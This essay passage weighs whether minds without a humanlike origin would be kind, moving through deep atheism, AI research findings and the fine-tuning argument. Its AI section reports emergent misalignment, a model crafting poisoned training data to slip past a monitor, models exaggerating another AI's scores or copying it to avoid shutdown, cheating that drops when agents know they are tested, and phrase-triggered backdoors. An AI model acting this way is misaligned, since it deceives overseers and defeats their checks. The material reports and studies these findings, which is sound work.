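Heylighen, who rejects the paperclip scenario, thinks intelligence depends on having a rich set of values. No agent can examine every consequence of every action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Living things cope because their values direct their attention. Their eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background. According to Heylighen, a mind that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would have no such filter and could not even finish listing possible obstacles, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

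Even if he is right, a mind could have a rich set of values that doesn't include kindness. His own account of evolution suggests that many would. He holds that natural selection promotes selfishness, that an organism at the most basic level cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, and that the resulting competition leads to dominance hierarchies and wars. He still expects AI systems to behave fairly ethically, because they learn from human writing. This explains how an artificial mind might acquire decent values from evolved minds, but it gives no reason to expect such values in a mind with no connection to evolved ones.

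*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) traces human values to something much simpler than the whole of human history, which might seem to offer more hope. It divides those values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, it draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The care system produces tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring. Because these systems depend mainly on regions beneath the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with thinking, Sarma and Hay suggest that engineers could combine mammalian values with an artificial intellect.

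Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis and say that an arbitrary AI's goals might be completely arbitrary from a human point of view. They distinguish mistakenly assuming that every AI will resemble us from deliberately building one that does. Builders would also have to choose which mammalian values to copy, since mammals feel rage as well as care. Byrnes would leave out the instincts that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. But he warns that sympathy alone might lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

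If an engineer could build the care system into a machine, then kindness depends on how a mind works now, and the machine would not need to have evolved. A sceptic who accepts step 1 should agree, since the orthogonality thesis allows for kind minds whether or not they evolved. An exact copy of a kind person would presumably be just as kind if it had formed by chance. The claim that only a humanlike origin could produce kindness therefore conflicts with the sceptic's own starting point.

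The cautious claim still stands, because kindness could be rare in minds without a history like ours. But evidence for this is hard to find, because every mind we know of, kind or unkind, either evolved or owes its existence to minds that did. We have no independent minds to compare them with.

### Deep atheism

Carlsmith describes an outlook that would make kindness surprising in anything except a human or something like one. He introduces it through Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears, loved them, and was eaten by one. The film director Werner Herzog thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith sees a similar attitude in Yudkowsky and calls it deep atheism. Besides not believing in a good God, a deep atheist does not trust nature, or even intelligence, since intelligence can discover facts and make plans but cannot supply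 a mind's most basic aims.

Part of the argument is that without a perfect God, we need evidence before we expect things to be good. If such a God had made everything, we could expect whatever exists to be good in some way, even when we couldn't see how. Otherwise, goodness is just one particular way for things to be. Carlsmith compares this to a murder with a million possible suspects, where it would be unreasonable to start by investigating Mortimer Snodgrass if nothing pointed to him. On this view, we should expect reality to be indifferent rather than good or bad.

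He admits that the argument is not rigorous and depends on what we count as good. Shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle, so if goodness is like a sandcastle, it is improbable. But if goodness is only the absence of suffering, the sand is already good. He also points out that evidence can quickly overturn a low prior. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but someone who can see a car has no reason to doubt that it is there.

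The reasoning would be circular as an argument against a good creator, because it uses the assumption that no good mind is responsible for reality to conclude what else we should stop trusting. Someone undecided about whether a good creator exists cannot start from that assumption. The sceptic can still use the comparison with the murder suspects, but it relies on the claim in step 3 that kindness is a very specific property.

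Deep atheists do trust human hearts. Nature was indifferent to us, but it happened to produce creatures who value love, friendship and pleasure. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a future not shaped by values inherited from humans would contain almost nothing of worth. In the sequel, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why we should trust even human hearts. Even if a good future needs human values, some humans would make terrible rulers, and he gives Stalin as a possible example.

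His more troubling examples involve people who mean well. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated endlessly, which Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies and ways of thinking, and may even write for the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. Carlsmith follows the reasoning to the point where each person can trust only their present self, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values.

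He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would make a much better future than a paperclip maximizer, and that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone with absolute power. Human societies don't rely on everyone having the same values, because they also have laws, rivals, and checks and balances. That is reassuring about human politics, but a creator's creatures have no means of restraining it. Still, the well-meaning people in his examples all care about other people's welfare, which is enough for benevolence, even though they disagree about what a good future would be.

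In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, commenters disagree about how common such concern is. One thinks most people care about others for their own sake, and that society would collapse if everyone behaved like a sociopath. Another thinks society works mostly through selfishness, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. If the second commenter is right, a human creator might do very little for its creatures, since they have nothing to offer in return.

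A mind might also behave well without being much like us. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with strange motives could still be safe if it reliably refused to do certain things. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be accurate enough to use even though it doesn't recognise cats the way people do. A creator might likewise have some alien rule against causing pain. Its creatures would be better off, but the creator would not be benevolent if it followed the rule without caring about their welfare.

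In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) responds to Carlsmith with a more hopeful view. He first points out that the name "deep atheism" is misleading, because someone could believe firmly in a cruel God. C. S. Lewis came close to this after his wife died of cancer, when he feared that humans might be rats in a laboratory.

Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He agrees that the universe as a whole seems indifferent or even hostile, but he finds it remarkable that small physical systems like us can understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe. We can easily imagine universes where nobody could understand or control anything, but ours allows immune systems, courts, and cities where most people live long lives. He also wonders whether aliens would evolve something like mammalian friendliness. If so, kindness would tend to emerge wherever life evolves, rather than being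 an accident of life on Earth.

This would make kindness more probable in any creator that had evolved, or in simulators descended from evolved beings. We could infer much less from it about a creator with no evolutionary history. A universe that permits kindness also doesn't need a kind maker. In the sequence Nielsen imagines, evolution leads to brutal competition, and then to suffering as well as friendliness. He also notes that nobody could ask the question in a universe too hostile for thinking beings, so we were bound to find ours at least friendly enough to live in.

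### A creator with no origin

A humanlike origin does not guarantee that a mind will be kind, and it does not seem necessary for kindness. It helps because it gives a mind motives that might extend to the beings it creates. How much it helps depends on whether those motives require the beings to give something back, and whether the mind recognises that they can suffer.

The God of theism is the hardest case for the claim that kindness needs a humanlike origin. God has no ancestors, genes or rivals, and was never a helpless infant. None of the evolutionary causes of kindness could have applied to God, so comparing God to a loving parent gives us no independent reason to expect love. But the evolutionary causes of selfishness and the desire to dominate could not have applied either, so the lack of an evolutionary past is, by itself, no more evidence of indifference than of kindness.

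In every case we know of, intelligence has an origin, just as kindness does. The ability to plan and to understand others evolved, as parental love did. If a mind could not be kind without such a history, it is hard to see how it could be intelligent without one. The sceptic's objection that kindness has to come from somewhere would then count against any mind that has always existed, whatever it wanted. Someone who allows that an intelligent creator might have no origin needs a separate reason to think its kindness would need one.

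Heylighen thinks values arise because living things are fragile and must constantly work to stay alive. He also thinks intelligence can't function without values to direct its attention. If both claims held for every possible mind, a creator such as God, whom nothing can harm, would have neither values nor intelligence. A theist can reply that the argument about attention applies only to minds that can't consider everything at once, and that an all-knowing mind doesn't need to choose what to notice.

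## What existing AI systems show about the claim

AI systems are the closest thing we have to a test of whether kindness is rare in minds without a history like ours. Nobody knows whether today's systems are minds in the full sense, but they can plan, hold conversations and direct other AI systems, and natural selection did not shape them.

Existing AI systems are not random draws from mind space, though. The best known are large language models, networks containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers until the network predicts the next word well in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then train it further towards conduct they have chosen, such as being helpful and refusing to assist with crimes. Companies also test their models, and are unlikely to release one that threatens its users. If nine out of ten chatbots turned out to be kind, we would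 learn something about the writing and the companies, but not that nine-tenths of possible minds are kind. In the formula that weighs minds by origin, these systems are evidence about only one term, the chance of kindness in a mind that learned from human text and whose makers wanted it to behave well.

Researchers can, however, change one part of an AI system's training and see what happens to the rest of its behaviour, which they cannot do with people.

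### Small changes with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which someone asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the retrained model a fixed set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment* quotes an answer from one retrained model that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

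In another version of the experiment, the person in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied the same code. A model trained on those examples stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone did not cause the bad behavior. A natural explanation is that the badly behaved model had learned what sort of character would secretly give people dangerous code, and then acted like that character in other situations.

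Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. They also found patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to badly behaved personas. The most influential pattern was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes having a knob that turns evil up or down.

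On the sceptic's picture of mind space, it is surprising that these models became malicious. Malevolence is as specific a goal as benevolence, so a mind changed at random should usually end up indifferent. The retrained models instead behaved like villains in human stories. They seem to have moved from one humanlike character to another, a very short distance in mind space.

The new character also depends on what the network was like before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a retrained model may answer some questions badly and others well. They could predict how well a model would answer a question after the narrow training by using its internal state as it read the same question before that training. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to misbehave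 on only one subject, but they had to change the training to achieve this. General misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more robust to small disturbances.

Training examples don't have to look sinister to make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could test its data against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. So someone could read all of such a model's training data and still be wrong about its values.

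Language models have learned concepts of both kindness and villainy from human writing, and training can apparently switch a model from one to the other with very little information. These results are some evidence that kindness need not take an enormous number of bits to specify, at least in a mind that already has the concept. They don't help estimate how often minds have the concept, or how often those that have it come to care.

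### Whether more capable models want the same things

The strongest version of the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Mazeika and colleagues gathered relevant evidence in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then looked for a utility function, a score for each outcome that would reproduce a model's choices. No such function can fit every choice if a model prefers curing a plague to building a library, the library to a statue, and the statue to the cure. The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better.

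This counts a little against Belrose and Pope's suggestion that a network's "goal" is only our summary of a collection of habits. But the evidence concerns models' stated preferences, and a model might act differently.

Consistency is compatible with any values, including cruel ones. Agreement among capable models would matter more, and Mazeika and colleagues did find that the scores of more capable models resemble one another more closely. But these models have all learned from much the same writing, and the more capable ones have learned it better. Students who study the same textbook carefully will give similar answers whether or not the textbook is right. To show that intelligence itself leads to shared values, we would need capable models that had learned from quite different sources. Some models also valued themselves above humans, which is not reassuring.

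### How models treat other models

AI systems now direct other AI systems, run experiments on them and help to train them. This is the nearest thing we have to a test of how an artificial mind would treat its creations. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines whether a model considers how its actions might benefit or harm another model for that model's own sake, which is close to the definition of benevolence used here. The study covered five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. Nobody knows whether language models can be harmed, so the experiments are evidence only about how the more powerful model behaves.

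In one experiment, a model supervised a second model, and a reviewer then left abusive comments on the second model's work. Claude comforted the second model most often, and Grok almost never did. Comforting was easier than acting against the abuse, and no model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10 per cent of its trials.

In another, a user asked a model to build experiments that might be bad for their subjects, for instance by giving an AI system an impossible task and recording its distress. The user never suggested that this could be a problem. In the experiments with impossible tasks, Claude gave the subject a way to quit 29 per cent of the time, GPT 18 per cent and Gemini 2 per cent. Claude also wrote a message to the subject 15 per cent of the time, explaining that it had been in an experiment and thanking it. When the user wanted to train a model in a way that would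 make its reports about its own welfare unreliable, Claude refused 98 per cent of the time. Kimi, the next most protective, refused 28 per cent of the time.

Averaged over seven settings, Claude showed apparent concern 38 per cent of the time and the other models between 27 and 32 per cent. Cassel and colleagues have ties to Anthropic, whose model came first, but several of their findings are unflattering to it:

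- Claude shared resources with GPT 51 per cent of the time when a label said the other model was Claude, and with Claude 15 per cent of the time when the label said GPT. Which model it was really dealing with made no significant difference.
- When its instructions made it responsible for how everyone's work turned out, Claude shared about as much as it could. When they told it to look after its own service, it shared almost nothing.
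- Claude worried more about larger models. Across 66 possible subjects, its concern rose closely with the number of adjustable values in the network (a rank correlation of 0.86). Asked to make a false promise to one of the smallest, it reasoned that lying to such a model was not a meaningful ethical issue.

The last finding may be the most worrying for created beings. Claude's attitude may be reasonable, since larger networks may be more likely to have welfare at all. But a creator would presumably be much larger than anything it made, and could dismiss its creations on the same grounds while being quite considerate towards its equals.

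Cassel and colleagues do not claim to know why the models behaved as they did. The models may have been concerned for another model's welfare, avoided anything that resembles harm, or followed human customs without caring about their purpose. Claude told one user that its design followed something like the principles of animal research, and its messages to subjects resemble those psychologists give human volunteers. It could have learned both practices from human writing.

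Concern for other models can also lead a model to disobey. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a study in which completing a task would cause another AI to be shut down. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI or rewarded them for doing so. Some exaggerated its performance to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, or copied it to another server. They did this even for AIs that had been hostile to them, though much less often. The researchers define the behaviour purely by its results and do not attribute social feelings to the models.

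A mind can protect its own kind without caring about others. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers and that some risked their own test scores to do so. But the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves, in which case their sacrifices were closer to self-interest than to altruism.

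Very little research has examined AI models that make or reshape other models. In work published by Anthropic, AI agents trained other models to be less deceptive and to have fewer of nine other failings, and the best method still worked on a model four and a half times larger. Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude do the reverse. In both cases the AI was carrying out an assigned task, so the results show how well it can shape another model's values, but not which values it would choose for a model it created.

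### What good behaviour is evidence of

An AI system that behaves well may have good values, or it may have noticed that somebody is testing it. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that made cheating easy. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured how agents behave. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative, from a couple of days' work, and cheating at a task isn't cruelty. But a model that behaves more honestly when told its behaviour is being measured could presumably behave more kindly then too.

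Anthropic looks for signs of this inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit. But cheema complains that the company does little to estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

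Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is kind if a model pretending to be kind would probably pass too. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be kind or pretending, and that a kind model would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time and a pretender 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of kindness only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If the pretender recognised every test and behaved exactly as a kind model would, even a thousand passes would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

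Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) may be the most thorough attempt to infer a model's values from its conduct. It draws on the company's experience with earlier models, its training of the current ones and its tests of them, and concludes that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It treats separately the possibility that a model behaves badly only in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues also showed that this is possible, by training a model that gave malicious answers only when a particular phrase was present. Attempts to remove emergent misalignment can leave it present in some contexts. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research review, reported in April 2026 that three remedies suppressed it on the standard test, but that it returned when a question resembled the original training examples.

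METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

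METR's reassurance depends on the AI being weak, so it would be worthless to the creatures of a universe-maker. But those creatures would have more reason than METR to trust good behavior. A model may behave well to avoid being retrained by its developers. Nobody could retrain an all-powerful creator, so if it treated its creatures well, it would be less likely to be pretending.

### Two ways to read the evidence

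Someone who thinks kindness needs a humanlike origin can say that language models have one. They never had parents or helpless young, but they learned from the writing of people who did. Several findings fit this view. Retrained models start to behave like recognisable villains, Claude's research ethics come from human practice, and models' bias towards their own model family closely resembles human loyalty to a group. On this view, a kind AI is not a counterexample to step 4 of the sceptic's argument, because its kindness came from humans through their writing.

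But the reading also weakens step 4, because enough contact with evolved creatures would then count as a humanlike origin. Such contact does not guarantee kindness, since human writing contains plenty of cruelty and the same network can learn to be kind or cruel.

The other reading is that a model's intelligence evidently does not keep it good, since training can easily reverse its conduct. A few thousand examples of bad code can make a capable model malicious, and a few hundred harmless ones can make it decent again. This supports the modest claim that intelligence is compatible with many goals. The support is limited because the experiments may have changed only which character the models play, and not the models' ultimate goals.

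Easy reversal also works in both directions, so it gives the sceptic no reason to think that benevolent minds are rare. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, suggests that narrow training in good behaviour might also spread, producing an "emergent alignment". The two readings are compatible, since human text may supply a range of characters from which training selects one.

Neither reading applies to a mind with no human input, and a minimal designer may be such a mind. The nearest examples are programs like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero has no concern for anyone, but it also has no information that anyone exists, so it can't show how a mind would act if it understood suffering and had never learned from people.

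## How a creator's motives enter the case for a creator

Anyone who argues that our universe had a creator needs some estimate of what that unknown creator would want, and we can't get one from today's AI systems. According to step 6 of the sceptical argument, conscious life is poor evidence for a creator, because most possible motives would give a creator no reason to make it. The fine-tuning argument, which starts from modern physics, is a good test of whether this step is right.

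### The fine-tuning argument

The laws of physics contain numbers that no known theory explains. Physicists have to measure these fundamental constants, such as the mass of the electron, but they can calculate what the universe would be like if the constants had been different. The cosmological constant, for example, affects how quickly the expansion of the universe speeds up. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, explains that if it had been much larger, the universe would have expanded too fast for complex structures to form. If it had been far enough below zero, the universe would have collapsed before such structures could form.

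Calling the physical constants fine-tuned means only that the values permitting life are a tiny part of the range of possible values, and doesn't assume that anyone tuned them. The argument is that life-permitting values would be extraordinarily unlikely if nobody chose them and much more likely if somebody did, so they are evidence that somebody did.

In *A Reasonable Little Question*, the cosmologist Luke Barnes (2020) estimates the chance that a universe's constants would permit life. He keeps the laws of physics fixed and varies only the constants. Current theories break down beyond a limit called the Planck scale, which gives some of the constants a finite range, and he spreads the probability evenly over that range. The chance of a life-permitting value is then at most 1 in 10⁹⁰ for the cosmological constant and at most 1 in 10³³ for a constant that helps to set the masses of particles.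 For three more constants, which affect the electron and the two lightest quarks, the combined chance is at most 1 in 10¹³. He treats the constants as independent and multiplies these chances, which gives less than 1 in 10¹³⁶.

This figure depends on his measure over the constants, just as any estimate of how rare kindness is depends on a measure over minds. It would also matter much less if there were a vast number of universes with different constants, because some would permit life by chance and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Barnes replies that no theory of such a multiverse is developed enough for us to know what a typical one would be like. Donahue grants the figure for the sake of argument so that he can ask a separate question about what a designer would do.

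### The sum over motives

The fine-tuning argument compares two likelihoods, and physics gives us only the one without a designer. To work out the other, we have to consider each motive a designer might have:

P(life | designer) = Σ P(motive) × P(life | motive)

To find the probability that a designer would make a universe that permits life, we multiply the probability of each motive by the probability that a designer with that motive would make such a universe, then add the results. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a designer wants living creatures, and that a designer with this motive is certain to make a life-permitting universe. Suppose there is also one chance in five that it wants black holes, and that a designer with this motive makes a life-permitting universe by accident one time in a million. If no other motive leads to such a universe, the total probability is 0.001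 plus 0.0000002, or very slightly more than one in a thousand.

One in a thousand is enormously greater than Barnes's 1 in 10¹³⁶, so with these numbers the constants would be overwhelming evidence for a designer. But the one in a thousand comes from invented numbers, and without a motive prior we can't calculate a real sum to compare with Barnes's figure. The physics doesn't rule out that life is even less probable with a designer than without one.

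Donahue calls this the divine psychology objection. Reasonable Faith's *Divine Psychology* discusses a version that the philosopher Kevin Scharp raised in a public debate with William Lane Craig, a well-known defender of the argument.

### What sceptics say we cannot know

Oppy, Friederich and Sober all doubt that we can predict what an unfamiliar designer would make. Donahue quotes Jan Narveson, who points out that a super-creator could have made the universe no matter what it was like. If so, the idea of a super-creator alone doesn't lead us to expect any particular universe.

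Neil Manson (2018), in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics*, gives two reasons to doubt that we can tell how likely God would be to make a fine-tuned universe. One is that God's mind would be so different from ours that we can't judge whether God would create anything at all. The other is that God would have so many options. An all-powerful God could make minds without bodies, or keep creatures alive by miracle in a universe whose laws would otherwise kill them. If we have no reason to think God prefers one option to another, the probability of a fine-tuned universe is the number of ways to make one divided by the number of ways to make any universe, and nobody knows how large the second number is.

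Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument partly agree. Robin Collins, who had earlier presented the argument as a case for design, changed his mind in *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (Internet Infidels, 2008). He now thinks the evidence doesn't support a designer with unspecified motives, because that hypothesis gives us no reason to expect a universe like ours. He still thinks it supports theism, which includes some claim about the creator's motives.

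The usual reply to the sceptics is to imagine evidence that nobody could resist. Suppose the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of Christian belief, in English. It would be absurd to dismiss this because we can't know whether God would want to write in the stars. Barnes, who credits this kind of reply to John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, uses it to test objections to the fine-tuning argument. An objection is flawed if it would also make us ignore the message in the stars.

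Manson answers that someone can be ignorant of some of God's motives without being ignorant of all of them. Donahue accepts this in general but thinks Manson's own reasons prove too much. If God's mind is too strange for us to predict, we can't predict what God would write in the stars either. And God would have as many ways of sending a message as of making a universe.

Boyce finds a better difference between the two cases. When we read the creed in the sky, we already know a good deal of human history, including that people believed in a God with certain intentions and wrote the creed. In the usual fine-tuning argument, the existence of life is the evidence, so we can't assume beforehand that there are any living things, let alone any creeds. We have to guess a designer's motives with almost no information.

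In an example of Collins's, a group of occultists announces, in front of witnesses, that a demon named Goodal wants Collins to roll a particular long sequence of numbers on a die. If he then rolls that sequence, their story gains support, because they named the demon's motive before seeing the result. The creed in the stars would support Christianity for the same reason. It would be much weaker evidence that whoever wrote it was good, since a vain being or a practical joker might write the same thing.

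The imagined message therefore shows that we sometimes know something about what a creator would do. As Donahue says, this is not enough to save the fine-tuning argument, because the probability that a designer would want life could be knowable but very small.

### Doing without a motive

Donahue considers three strategies for answering the sceptics. The first is to argue that we don't need to estimate the designer's motives, perhaps because the constants are too improbable to be due to chance. His poker example has already shown why that argument fails.

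Hawthorne and Isaacs (2018), in *Fine-tuning Fine-tuning*, argue that the fine-tuning argument is legitimate because life-permitting physics is more likely if God exists. In Donahue's account, they think we are uncertain enough about what God likes that the chance of God making a fine-tuned universe must be far greater than one in 10¹²⁰. Donahue replies that his own chance of winning the lottery is also tiny, but he has no reason to think it would be greater if God existed. We can't assume that something is more probable with God just because it is very improbable without God.

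He is right about that inference, but Hawthorne and Isaacs have a point about confidence. Someone who gives less than one chance in 10¹²⁰ that a designer wants life is more certain than we are of almost anything. We can reasonably give one person a tiny chance of winning a lottery because we know there are many other tickets just like theirs. The sceptic would need a similar reason to think that wanting life is only one of at least 10¹²⁰ equally likely motives.

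Barnes thinks the sceptic has the burden of showing this, and warns that if even one theory had an unknowable probability, we couldn't work out the probability of anything else, because we test each theory by comparing it with all its rivals. Donahue agrees that we should try to estimate the probability, but thinks whoever is making the argument should do it.

### Writing the motive into the hypothesis

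Another strategy is to change the hypothesis to include the creator's motive. The philosopher Jason Waller says the hypothesis is that a godlike thing exists and wanted intelligent life, not merely that one exists. Similarly, detectives ask whether Smith murdered Charles, not just whether Smith did something at the crime scene.

If an all-powerful designer wants life, the probability that the universe permits life is 1, so this may look like a complete solution. But the new hypothesis makes two claims, and its prior has to cover both:

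P(designer who wants life) = P(designer) × P(wants life | designer)

Suppose the probability that a designer exists is one in ten, and the probability that a designer would want life is one in a million. If the hypothesis is only that a designer exists, its prior is one in ten and its likelihood is one in a million. If the hypothesis is that a designer who wants life exists, its prior is one in ten million and its likelihood is 1. Either way, the prior multiplied by the likelihood is one in ten million. Donahue points out that if we don't know how probable it is that a designer would want life, we don't know the prior of the second hypothesis.

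Collins uses another demon to make the same mistake easier to see. He imagines rolling a die twenty times and getting an ordinary jumble of numbers, which had about one chance in 3.6 million billion of coming up. Afterwards he invents a demon whose favourite sequence is this one. The demon explains the rolls perfectly, but no one should believe in it, because there was no reason before the rolls to expect a demon that favoured that sequence.

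An opponent of design can also add an assumption that guarantees the evidence. The hypothesis that there is only one universe, which is undesigned but happens to permit life, makes life certain too. Collins says this hypothesis suffers from "probabilistic tension", meaning that one part of it is very improbable given the rest. He compares it to a defendant's claim that someone else with almost identical fingerprints touched the murder weapon. The claim fits the evidence, but the coincidence makes it hard to believe. Adding a motive to the designer hypothesis creates the same problem unless we have independent reason to expect that motive.

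Assuming the motive can still help us study a different question. In *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, Dorst and Dorst (2020) assume that any designer would make life, and ask whether we learn anything more about design by discovering that very few settings of the constants permit life. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg thinks not, because a designer who could choose any life-permitting universe is no more likely than chance to choose one with such restrictive laws. Roger White thinks we do. A designer might choose the laws for other reasons and then adjust the constants until life was possible, so restrictive laws would not prevent the designer from making life.

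Dorst and Dorst show that we don't have to be sure White is right. If only one setting in 10⁵³ permits life, their conclusion follows as long as we give his view more than two chances in 10⁵³. To avoid it, a person would have to think White's view less likely than 175 heads in a row. A hypothesis about a designer may therefore need very little probability. But this probability concerns how a designer who already wants life would make it, so it doesn't help us judge whether a designer would want life.

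### Counting a designer's reasons

Donahue's remaining strategy is to show that the probability that a designer would want life is not absurdly low. Barnes tries to do this by counting reasons. If a designer has *n* possible reasons for making a universe, and we know nothing about which it would act on, then each has a probability of about 1/*n*. To get a minimum probability of life, he assumes that no reason except wanting life would lead to it. He then argues that there are fewer than 10¹³⁶ reasons as plausible as wanting life. Even if there were 10⁹⁰, life would be 10⁴⁶ times more probable with a designer than by chance.

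Donahue objects that a designer could have endless reasons for choosing a universe's constants. A designer might want black holes, or exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the range that permits life. He takes another example from the philosopher Philip Goff. The strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has a value of 0.007 in our universe. If only universes with a value of 0.009 contained exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, we could say that 0.009 is fine-tuned for that number of neutrons. Any set of constants is fine-tuned for something, and a designer might have wanted that thing.

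Barnes told Donahue that a creator's other possible motives must also be as plausible as wanting life, and perhaps as simple. Donahue answers that wanting three electrons takes no longer to describe. This is a good reply if wanting life has to be simpler than every rival motive, but it doesn't have to be. If we halve a motive's weight for each extra bit in its description, the weights of infinitely many motives can still add up to 1. A motive's description would have to be about 450 bits long for its weight to fall to 1 in 10¹³⁶. A mind with a billion concepts, including life, needs only about 30 bits to pick out life. The choice of measure is open to the usual doubts, but under this one the sceptic can't win just by listing strange motives.

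### Whether life's value would move a designer

Donahue relies on an argument from the philosopher Michael Rota, similar to one of Goff's, that conscious, embodied beings have objective value, so any designer would have a powerful reason to make them. We can see no comparable reason to make a universe of three iron atoms. When we can see a powerful reason for someone to act and no equally powerful reason against it, we should give some real probability to their acting. So there is a real probability that a designer would make life.

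One objection is that this assumes moral realism. Donahue replies that it only requires us to give moral realism some chance of being true. If that chance is one in a billion, and a designer would make life one time in a billion if moral realism is true, the two chances multiply to one in 10¹⁸. That is still 10¹¹⁸ times greater than Barnes's figure. Another objection is that our universe might contain more bad than good, which would give a designer a reason not to make it. Donahue thinks we can't add up the value of everything in the universe.

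The harder objection is that a designer might prefer three iron atoms. Donahue admits that it is difficult to say exactly where this objection goes wrong, but he tries to show that it must go wrong somewhere. He imagines astronomers finding the first thousand digits of pi in the faint radiation from the early universe. He thinks everyone would conclude that an intelligence had put them there, and nobody would worry that it might not care about mathematically important numbers. In his view, we would be impressed because pi is objectively significant, and the value of life is significant in the same way.

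But a designer who makes life because life is good has to care about what is good, while one who writes out pi does not. Pi is useful to almost any mind that studies shapes or physics, and a mind that wanted others to notice it would choose something they were likely to recognise. A paperclip maximizer could write out pi to announce itself without thinking the number had any value. The digits of pi would therefore be strong evidence of intelligence and almost no evidence of concern for living things.

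Rota argues that because there is a reason to make life, a designer might well act on it. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent mind could fail to recognise such a reason, or recognise it and not be moved by it. A sand counter has, in Rota's sense, a powerful reason to make living things, but it will make sand instead. Rota's argument is convincing for a mind that would be moved by moral truths, and Swinburne and others have tried to show that an all-powerful and all-knowing mind would be like that. But the argument can't show that a minimal designer is at all likely to want life.

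The fine-tuning argument needs much less than that. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that moral realism is true, one in a thousand that a designer would then know the moral truths, and one in a thousand that knowing them would lead it to make life. Multiplying these gives one in a billion, which is vastly greater than 1 in 10¹³⁶. Other possible designers might have no interest in life or even hate it, but they can't cancel this one out, because no term in the sum over motives is negative. The orthogonality thesis is only that such designers are possible. To block the argument, the sceptic would have to show that less than about one part in 10¹³⁶ of the probability belongs to designers that make life.

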